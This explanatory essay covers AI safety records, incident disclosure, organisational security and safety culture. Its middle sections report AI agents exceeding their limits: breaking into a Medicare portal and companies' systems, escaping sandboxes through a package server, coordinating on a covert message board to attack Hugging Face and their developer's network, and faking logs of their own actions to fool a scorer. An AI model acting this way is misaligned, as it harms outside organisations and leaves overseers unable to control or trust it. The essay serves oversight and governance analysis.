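The Ministry of Defence paid the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, to write a safety case for the aircraft between April 2001 and March 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

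In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a conference talk to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) reports that none of the people who flew or maintained the RAF's Nimrod at its home base had helped to write its safety case, and that very few knew it existed. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation. About 40% of its risks were still open or poorly dealt with, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. A reprint of the inquiry's summary, Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the work became a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

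The document's long list of unfinished items was a sign of the danger, but nobody with authority acted on it. *The Nimrod Review* found that the independent adviser, a company called QinetiQ, had approved the work without reading the reports.

Other military safety cases had similar problems. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen common faults, including excessive length (partly to justify the bill), equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and audits that checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the argument was sound. A public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints several years earlier. Haddon-Cave is also wary of the diagrams engineers use to lay out safety arguments, some of them yards long, because they start from the goal of showing that the system is safe and their complexity can reassure people who ought to be worried.

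He still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write short safety cases in-house, with a major role for front-line staff, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later considered and rejected risk cases.

### Records that inform and records that protect their author

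A record is informative if a reader could use it to argue against its author. The Nimrod safety case listed the open hazards but still failed this test, because its length and confident conclusion hid them from readers who had no time to search. A record can be accurate in every line and still only protect its author, by letting somebody show later that the work was done.

Developers write most system cards for models they have already decided to release, so the conclusion is rarely surprising. Readers can learn more from what a company included despite having a reason to leave it out, such as Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Opus 4.

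Candid records can be used against the company that wrote them, which partly explains why they are rare. When xAI rated the risk of sexualised deepfakes as low, it left a document that the Canadian privacy commissioner could later hold against it. A company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer to write less, but staff who write down only what would look good in court also hide their doubts from the executives who have to decide.

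One practical check would be to ask a colleague who opposes the release to find the weakest step in the record's argument. If she can find it in an hour, the record serves its purpose. If she can't, either the argument is excellent or the author has obscured the problem, and it is worth finding out which.

### Incidents that came to light late

In 2026 AI agents acted on real websites without their developers' authorisation, and in several cases the developers noticed only weeks or months later. The best-documented case is a breach of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

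OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally |
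| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator had been told |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It missed the breach at the time and found it only in a later review of billions of agent runs, so earlier detection would have needed better monitoring. OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, so the second delay had a different cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have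 shared its early findings.

The email was fairly informative. OpenAI described how the model had got in and what it had read, and said there was no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. But the company called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an address for tips from the public. Agency staff spent the next few days checking whether the vulnerability was real. The government took nine days to tell its own senior officials, which was a comparatively short delay but still slow.

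*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for companies and governments to report such incidents.

#### Claude's false tip

Anthropic's models also accessed websites they shouldn't have. Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

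On 9 October, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting round restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. The company notified each government agency concerned, but it named none of the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had good reason to make less information public than it held privately, but outsiders can't judge from the public record how serious each case was.

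#### Logs that nobody had read

Anthropic had stored the evidence of its most serious incidents before it went looking for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company began checking its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By 30 July the company had found three cases, going back to April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

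Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model did, but missed some. Staff came across the missing set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

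A log is useful as an incident record only once somebody reads it, which took up to seven months here. But these events are also some of the best evidence that incident records work. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for the same problem within two days and find it within nine. Anthropic might eventually have found the break-ins without the announcement, but it had held the logs of the January case for half a year without discovering it.

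The Medicare case suggests that sending the warning before the explanation would be an easy improvement. On 12 August OpenAI could have told Services Australia which portal its agent had entered, when, and how, and promised the rest later. The agency could then have started fixing the vulnerability four weeks earlier, whatever the investigation found.

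## Organisational security

Organisational security is meant to keep a developer from losing control of its safeguards, or of the model itself, to an outsider, an insider or one of its own AI agents. This can happen even when the developer has chosen good safeguards, paid for them and documented them.

Organisational security is distinct from model safety and from secrecy. Model safety is about how a model behaves. A safe model doesn't try to leave its test environment, while a secure company stops any model that tries. Secrecy is about what a company publishes. A company can publish its methods in full and still guard its weights, and an intruder can read the internal messages of a company that publishes nothing.

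### What safeguards take for granted

Most safeguards work only under three assumptions:

- the developer keeps the model's weights
- nobody inside can quietly remove the safeguard
- tests run where the developer thinks they do.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors, and can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The developer can't get the weights back. RAND's (2024) study of how to protect model weights cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, but puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). At that price, a thief could generate about 150 million unmonitored words for $1,000.

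An insider who removes a safeguard can leave a company worse off than if it had never had one, because colleagues keep relying on it and may assume nothing is wrong when a monitor raises no alerts. The insider may also be an AI agent with access to the code or the logs.

If a test environment is open to the internet without the developer's knowledge, a simulated attack can become a real one. Claude broke into three companies' systems this way after Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In a statement quoted in Capacity's *How Anthropic AI was able to hack three companies*, Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" for the access. The mistake harmed outsiders and also made the results harder to interpret, since a model that attacks what it believes is a pretend target may treat real ones differently.

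In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) therefore count information security among the evidence a developer should present when it argues that a model is safe. But safety doesn't depend equally on all three assumptions. Guarding the weights mostly delays misuse, because downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. That delay is useful if defenders use it to prepare. Protecting weights from theft is irrelevant for a developer that publishes them.

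### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop one of these classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget for the operation, up to |
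|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for opportunities | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

The experts agreed that insiders are a significant danger, and they mostly agreed about what the weaker attackers can do. They disagreed much more about what states can do.

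RAND defines the levels by which attackers a company can withstand, so a company can drop a level without changing anything if attackers improve. AI agents that find software flaws cheaply give a small gang some of the abilities that used to require a large team. A developer that reached SL3 in 2024 may well have needed stronger defences to stay there in 2026.

#### Where developers stand

No frontier developer publishes an independently checked RAND security level. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that companies don't state their levels publicly and that researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own laptops.

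The companies mostly claim security against non-state attackers. When Anthropic activated its stricter security standard in May 2025, it said the standard should stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It did not claim protection against employees who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that handle the weights, or against states that specifically target the company. This is roughly RAND's SL3 without the most dangerous insiders. xAI said in August 2025 that it could prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor", which might mean anyone from a hobbyist to a gang with a million dollars. Google DeepMind's framework recommends particular RAND levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but these recommendations are not claims that the company has reached those levels.

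The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what a data centre would need to reach SL5, is still being drafted, and its first version appeared only in 2026. Developers that expect top-priority attacks by states are therefore building models faster than anyone can secure them against such attacks.

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In summer 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running them as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, without the safeguards of its public products. The agents could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they turned this server into a message board and then into a route to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,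 estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI was wrong about where the tests were running. The failure was partly technical, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, but staff also had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
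| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the agents' activity, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the shared server, and took it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
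| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |

The alert of 27 June is the best evidence of an organisational failure. According to OpenAI's technical report, two weeks before the break-in, responders correctly worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also recounts, the on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. There was an innocent explanation available, since the agents were supposed to hack, but their task did not include hacking the server the test depended on.

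OpenAI also failed to pass on what it knew. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not realise what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen one in May. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but the agents soon replaced it.

OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is a plausible argument for wider monitoring, but the company had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring methods. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test run, so an earlier alert helps only if somebody is prepared to stop the test.

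#### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models and datasets, which would have put their many users at risk. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

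On 13 July the agents began attacking OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached stored cloud credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products.

This also cast doubt on the assumption about insiders, because an agent with administrator access can do much of what a disloyal employee can. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful fakes, all small in scale. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than the staff, but the fakes could also have misled anyone who later used those records to investigate.

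#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has restricted connections out of its research computers and now runs untrusted code behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that one flaw should no longer be enough to allow an escape. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty about such an alert should therefore stop a test, whereas the test on 27 June continued by default. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

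The rule might not have helped in June if staff had rated the alert as minor. OpenAI is therefore also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. The company's need to clarify this after the break-in suggests that it had not settled these responsibilities beforehand.

Better model behaviour would also have helped. In an early experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products made a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. If the same reduction applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. Those seven might still find a way out and tell the other agents, so the company would need the isolation too.

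California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

### A start-up in Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They entered through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report, says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages between staff. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that they also reached some customers' contact and account details.

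Anthropic said the intrusion did not reach its model weights, its source code or users' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral, which has an interest in making the intrusion sound serious, said it had followed research standards.

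On this account, none of the three assumptions failed, because the weights were not stolen and the safeguards stayed in place. But the stolen information could help somebody attack them later. Salaries and job offers show who might accept a bribe or a rival's offer, and internal messages make it easier to impersonate a colleague. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and access through suppliers.

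Blocking Cathedral's agents dealt with this intrusion but did not fix the general weakness. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone. A developer that isolates its weights perfectly may still be exposed through sales software that thousands of other firms also use.

### A recording device at OpenAI

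On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September, about two days after it was installed. Camera footage showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, and security staff later found a similar device in a bag that also held his identity card. Ifeng, a Chinese news outlet, reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

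ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials saw an effort to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). It is less clear what the device captured, because its contents were encrypted.

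If the allegation is true, the company could no longer assume that its staff were trustworthy. The target was conversations rather than a safeguard, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* observes that a brief conversation may give away some of a company's know-how, which companies can't isolate in one place as they can with weights. A rival that learned how to train a model more efficiently could build its own version without OpenAI's safeguards.

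Staff reportedly investigated by examining the device, reviewing footage and watching the room. They found the first device quickly, which is mildly reassuring. But the two October cases don't show that the companies' weights are well protected, since there is no public evidence that either intruder tried to reach them.

### What security costs research

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to let fewer people in. Suppose that each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them, and that these chances are independent. (The figures are invented.)

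| People who can copy the weights | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 70 | 7% |
| 50 | 5% |

A company that cuts access from 1,000 people to 50 improves its security a lot, with a 95% reduction in the number of people who have access. Adding 20 safety researchers would still leave a 93% reduction, but a security team that is responsible for leaks, and not for missed dangers, will probably object.

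Need-to-know rules can deny safety staff access to information as well as model weights. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which allowed only staff admitted to a project to discuss it, and had used it for the o1 model. A safety researcher who hasn't been admitted can't test the model or tell its developers about a method they should apply before training begins.

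Stronger security also slows work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused a type of training on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Much of the disruption was to capabilities work, and OpenAI moved staff to security and safety in the meantime. But the new restrictions also apply to safety tests, which often need unusual software or models without normal safeguards.

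Outside testers are even easier to refuse, because their work rarely helps a product ship and each of them is another person who might leak something. Security is a legitimate reason to restrict their access, but a company can also use it as an excuse to avoid having its safeguards examined.

### Deep access without a copy of the weights

Safety researchers often need to use a model in ways that customers can't, but they seldom need a copy of it. RAND similarly says that most of a developer's own staff can work through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. In the table above, giving 20 researchers such an interface would add almost nothing to the risk of a leak.

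Secure evaluation arrangements let outsiders test a model without the weights leaving the developer. The evaluators work on the developer's premises or computers, where they run tests on the model and, when necessary, read its internal signals. A contract settles in advance what they may publish. Ideally, the developer also can't see exactly which tests they run, so it can't train its model to pass them.

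Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for "deep, secure access" that covers training processes, internal records and interviews with staff as well as models. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers.

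One proposal grades audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they give. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, at which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal calls for the leading developers to reach the second level soon, by giving auditors more access to non-public information. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. Immature methods are therefore part of the problem, but companies could adopt the second level without waiting for new research.

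#### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented recent example of an AI company giving outside researchers access to internal data. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them use AI models at unusually high speed to analyse the data. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they could state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the report.

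The outside investigators learned things that customer access would never have revealed, including how agents recruited one another and why they attacked Hugging Face. But the investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or the company's response and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

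A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation conducted on restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR itself has called for investigations into root causes, including whether a developer's planned fixes would work. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

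A narrow scope allowed a quick first investigation while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, but only some of the restrictions had much to do with security. Removing secrets from a report protects the company's technology, while leaving out how its staff responded to the warnings mostly protects the company from criticism. A later investigation could cover the staff's response without access to the model weights.

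## Safety culture and the freedom to raise concerns

When OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the security alert of 27 June 2026, they correctly worked out that agents were misusing a shared server but let the test continue. Their decision probably depended in part on safety culture, including how seriously the people around them took such warnings and whether stopping an expensive test would have earned them thanks or complaints.

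### The nuclear industry's definition

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded during a safety test. Kroll and colleagues recount that the plant had delayed the test for hours, until late at night, to keep supplying power to factories with end-of-quarter quotas, and that the late shift didn't recognise the danger the delay created.

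The term "safety culture" spread before anyone had settled its meaning. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The agency still uses nearly the same wording in its 2016 standard, as quoted in *Safety culture* (2019) on ICRPaedia, an online reference on radiation protection.

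On this definition, managers provide clear responsibilities, enough staff and sensible rewards, and staff respond with a questioning attitude. Good practices don't count if people apply them mechanically. The group expected every organisation to answer "But this is what we do already", so it added pages of questions that are harder to dismiss, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens.

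A company can have a written safety policy and good intentions but still have a poor safety culture. Staff may never have read the policy. Even if nearly all of them care about safety, they will keep quiet if they expect every concern to be overruled to meet the launch date.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It means employees' perceptions of how their organisation handles safety, which researchers measure with a survey at one point in time. Most of the numbers in this field are about climate, because nobody has a good way to measure culture directly.

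### How culture could carry research into use

The IAEA's advisers wanted research organisations to follow relevant work around the world and promptly report it to the people accountable for safety. In an AI company, a worrying result may have to pass through several people before it reaches someone who can delay a release, so a modest change in how often each person passes on warnings can greatly change how many arrive. In a hypothetical chain of four people, raising the share of warnings each passes on from 70% to 90% would raise the share that arrives from 24% to 66%.

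People are more likely to pass on bad news if it doesn't get them into trouble. The IAEA's advisers recommend treating errors mainly as something to learn from and encouraging staff to report their own. They still want discipline for gross negligence, but never in a way that encourages people to hide mistakes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends the same balance for AI, under the name "just culture".

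*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) reports interviews with people who build AI systems. Some described bonuses for staff who had written up a hazard that later turned out to be real. But one systems engineer complained that colleagues withheld details from a safety team because they thought its members weren't "technical enough", and a consultant said some organisations carried out hazard analysis mainly to placate newer employees. These are a few people's impressions, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

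Managers can also dismiss a finding after they receive it. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a test that revealed the bank's exposure to rising interest rates, then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, said the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings on Instagram and teenage girls' mental health.

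#### Rewarding a delay

When a researcher holds up a launch for a week over a safety concern, colleagues see the disruption. If the concern was right, the delay prevents the harm, so nobody can point to it. Rewards will therefore favour whoever ships on time unless managers deliberately correct for this. The IAEA's advisers want nuclear plants to tie incentives to safety as well as output, and managers to talk to staff who worry about a delayed restart and make clear that safety comes first.

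Time pressure can spoil a safeguard even when nobody opposes it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of hazard analysis for AI products, works through a case in which an analyst doesn't have time before the launch to review a dataset and tell the product manager what a safety filter must do, so the company ships a badly designed filter. Investigators might well conclude later that filters were an immature method.

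#### When small deviations become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed to keep hot gas from escaping. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. The night before the launch, several of them warned that the cold would make the seals less reliable, but managers at NASA and its contractor approved it anyway.

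The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study Kroll and colleagues draw on, called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. The damage exceeded what the design allowed, but each shuttle that came back safely made it look a little more acceptable, until people saw it as an ordinary feature of the rocket. On this account, nobody had to be reckless, because at each step people judged the damage by the standard they had accepted the previous time.

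Wasil and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who answered this reasoning by saying that surviving a warning sign once does not guarantee surviving it again unless people completely understand the sign. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, but a run that long would have happened about 29% of the time even if every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster.

Events at OpenAI over the summer fit this pattern fairly well. Staff first saw agents getting round their limits in late May, and nothing terrible followed. A month later, the on-call staff let similar behaviour continue. However, no outsider has published a study of how they reasoned.

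### Surveys of climate and records of accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of safety in workplaces such as steel mills, hospitals and shops. It distinguished an individual worker's perception of safety from group safety climate, a perception that workers share. A survey counted as measuring the group only if its members' answers agreed closely.

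They found that group safety climate had a stronger association with accidents and injuries than anything else they examined, including workers' personalities. They had expected only a weak link, because climate acts indirectly, by changing what workers know and how motivated they are. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several other reviews that also found climate to be a robust predictor of safety outcomes.

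"Predictor" is a statistical term here and doesn't imply a cause. Correlations between climate and injuries in this literature are mostly between about 0.2 and 0.4 in size, so climate accounts for perhaps 4% to 16% of the variation in injuries. Many of the 90 studies also asked the same workers about climate and accidents at the same time, and a worker who has just been hurt may well rate the employer poorly on safety.

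*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) tested this by separating studies that measured climate before the injuries from studies that measured it afterwards. An organisation's safety climate was more closely related to past injuries than to later ones, so accidents may shape climate more than climate prevents accidents. A better climate was still somewhat associated with fewer later injuries. Of the parts of climate, workers' belief that managers were committed to safety predicted injuries best.

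Injury records can also be misleading, because workers don't report every injury. Beus and colleagues cite an official American audit suggesting that workers leave up to two thirds of injuries unreported, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. If one site has 30 injuries a year and its staff report 90% of them, while another has 50 and its staff report 40%, the records will show 27 injuries at the safer site and 20 at the more dangerous one. Likewise, an AI company that discloses many incidents may have a better safety culture than one that discloses none.

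The most relevant study from a high-hazard industry is by Stephanie Morrow and colleagues. In 2014 they compared survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, nearly all of those in the United States, with official measures of the sites' performance. Sites with better answers tended to do better on some measures in the same year and, less clearly, in the following year. With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker effects. It also tested many pairs of measures, some of which would correlate by chance.

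A good injury record is also weak evidence that a company will avoid disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its falling personal injury rate for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating how often its chatbot refuses rude requests as evidence that its systems won't cause a disaster.

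There are too few frontier developers to repeat the nuclear study on them. With five companies, the correlation would have to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant, and no plausible effect of culture is that strong. The case for safety culture at AI companies therefore rests on individual episodes and on analogy with other workplaces, where the measured effect is real but probably modest.

### High reliability and normal accidents

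In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous technology with surprisingly few accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations attend to small irregularities, value maintenance as highly as novelty, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to punish someone. They spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who decides, and they have people check one another's work.

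Charles Perrow, another sociologist, thought that no culture could make some systems safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if its staff are excellent and every part works as designed. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one failure spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds new interactions. Perrow recommended redesigning or abandoning the worst of these systems.

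These theories are hard to test against each other. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. Perrow's followers can explain any long run without an accident by saying that the accident hasn't happened yet. The best-known attempt at a test is Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which examines the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. This case should have favoured high reliability theory, since the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan found a long series of near-accidents, some caused partly by safety measures. But none led to an accidental nuclear explosion, so supporters of high reliability theory can also cite the record as evidence.

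Frontier AI clearly has the complexity that Perrow describes, as OpenAI found when its agents used a software package server to reach the internet. It is less tightly coupled than a nuclear plant, and the degree of coupling is partly a matter of choice. A reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, but a company can halt a training run if it accepts the loss of money and time. Safety culture can therefore do more to prevent accidents in AI than Perrow's theory would allow at a nuclear plant, provided that staff are willing to halt the run. It can do much less once an agent has copied itself to someone else's computers.

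Kroll and colleagues don't fully side with either theory. They warn managers against treating culture as something they can install, though they note that some kinds of team training do help junior staff to challenge senior ones. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when the rest of the team knows the dissent is a formality. Permission to object isn't enough either. The engineers who feared for Challenger were able to object and did, but the launch went ahead. An objection can change the outcome only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive. Culture therefore depends on decision rights, and a company that works only on openness may still have accidents that its staff warned about.

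### Can a company build a safety culture in a race?

*Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (Manheim, 2023) argues that most safety measures turn into box-ticking when people don't care about safety. Companies that don't care will avoid regulation or make it useless, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests. Audits, standards and risk analysis can help people who do care.

This is too strong for methods that work without anyone's enthusiasm, such as the antiseptic in the hospital studies or a filter on requests. But somebody still has to decide to install a filter, and methods that depend on judgment need much more cooperation. *From Silos to Systems* describes a circular problem with one such method, a form of hazard analysis first developed for other industries. Using the analysis could help a company build a safety culture, but companies will adopt it only if they already value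 safety enough to pay for it.

Manheim gives several reasons why AI companies will find a safety culture hard to build:

- People in the field don't agree on what the risks are.
- Most of the harm would be rare, in the future, or suffered by someone else, whereas a pilot who ignores a fault is also on the plane.
- Safety cultures usually grow around routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known dangers better than new ones.
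- The industry took its habits from academia, where few researchers worry about the effects of their work, and from start-ups, which like to move fast.
- Companies mostly don't hire people for their attitude to safety.

Some of this has become outdated since 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own network, so its staff have experienced a failure firsthand. The company now monitors agents daily, and its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is the kind of drill Manheim thought was missing.

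The race itself is harder to avoid. The IAEA's advisers assume that a plant has enough experienced staff to work "without undue haste or pressure". OpenAI said it merged safety into research because of shorter release cycles. Kroll and colleagues list constant rush among the conditions that precede disasters, because people who fall behind make up the time by cutting safety margins. A company could relieve the pressure without delaying the launch by hiring more safety staff or automating more of its tests, but this would not help with findings that need weeks of thought.

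Being in a careful industry may not protect a company from commercial pressure, either. Aviation has one of the strongest safety cultures of any industry, but *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* points out that Boeing's culture still allowed unsafe design choices. Regulators grounded its 737 MAX for well over a year after two crashes. AI companies don't have an industry-wide safety culture like aviation's.

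### Promises to staff who speak up

SaferAI's study of 12 companies' safety frameworks includes three criteria on culture. They cover whether leaders clearly commit to managing risk ("tone from the top"), whether attention to risk is part of daily work, and whether staff can report concerns safely.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives eight of the 12 companies scores of 10% or less for daily work. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for holding regular safety drills and interviewing its engineering teams about early signs of risk. Anthropic scored 50%, mainly for compulsory training in information security, which is only one part of safety.

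xAI also got 50% for daily work, because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and another 50% for tone from the top, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". This is the company that rated sexualised deepfakes a low risk, so a high score for a sentence in a framework isn't much evidence of a culture.

Protection for people who speak up is easier to judge from documents, because it consists partly of legal promises. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI assessed let staff report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of it. In the policy, Anthropic also promised to provide a way to take complaints about that officer to the board, to protect staff from retaliation, and to avoid contracts that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

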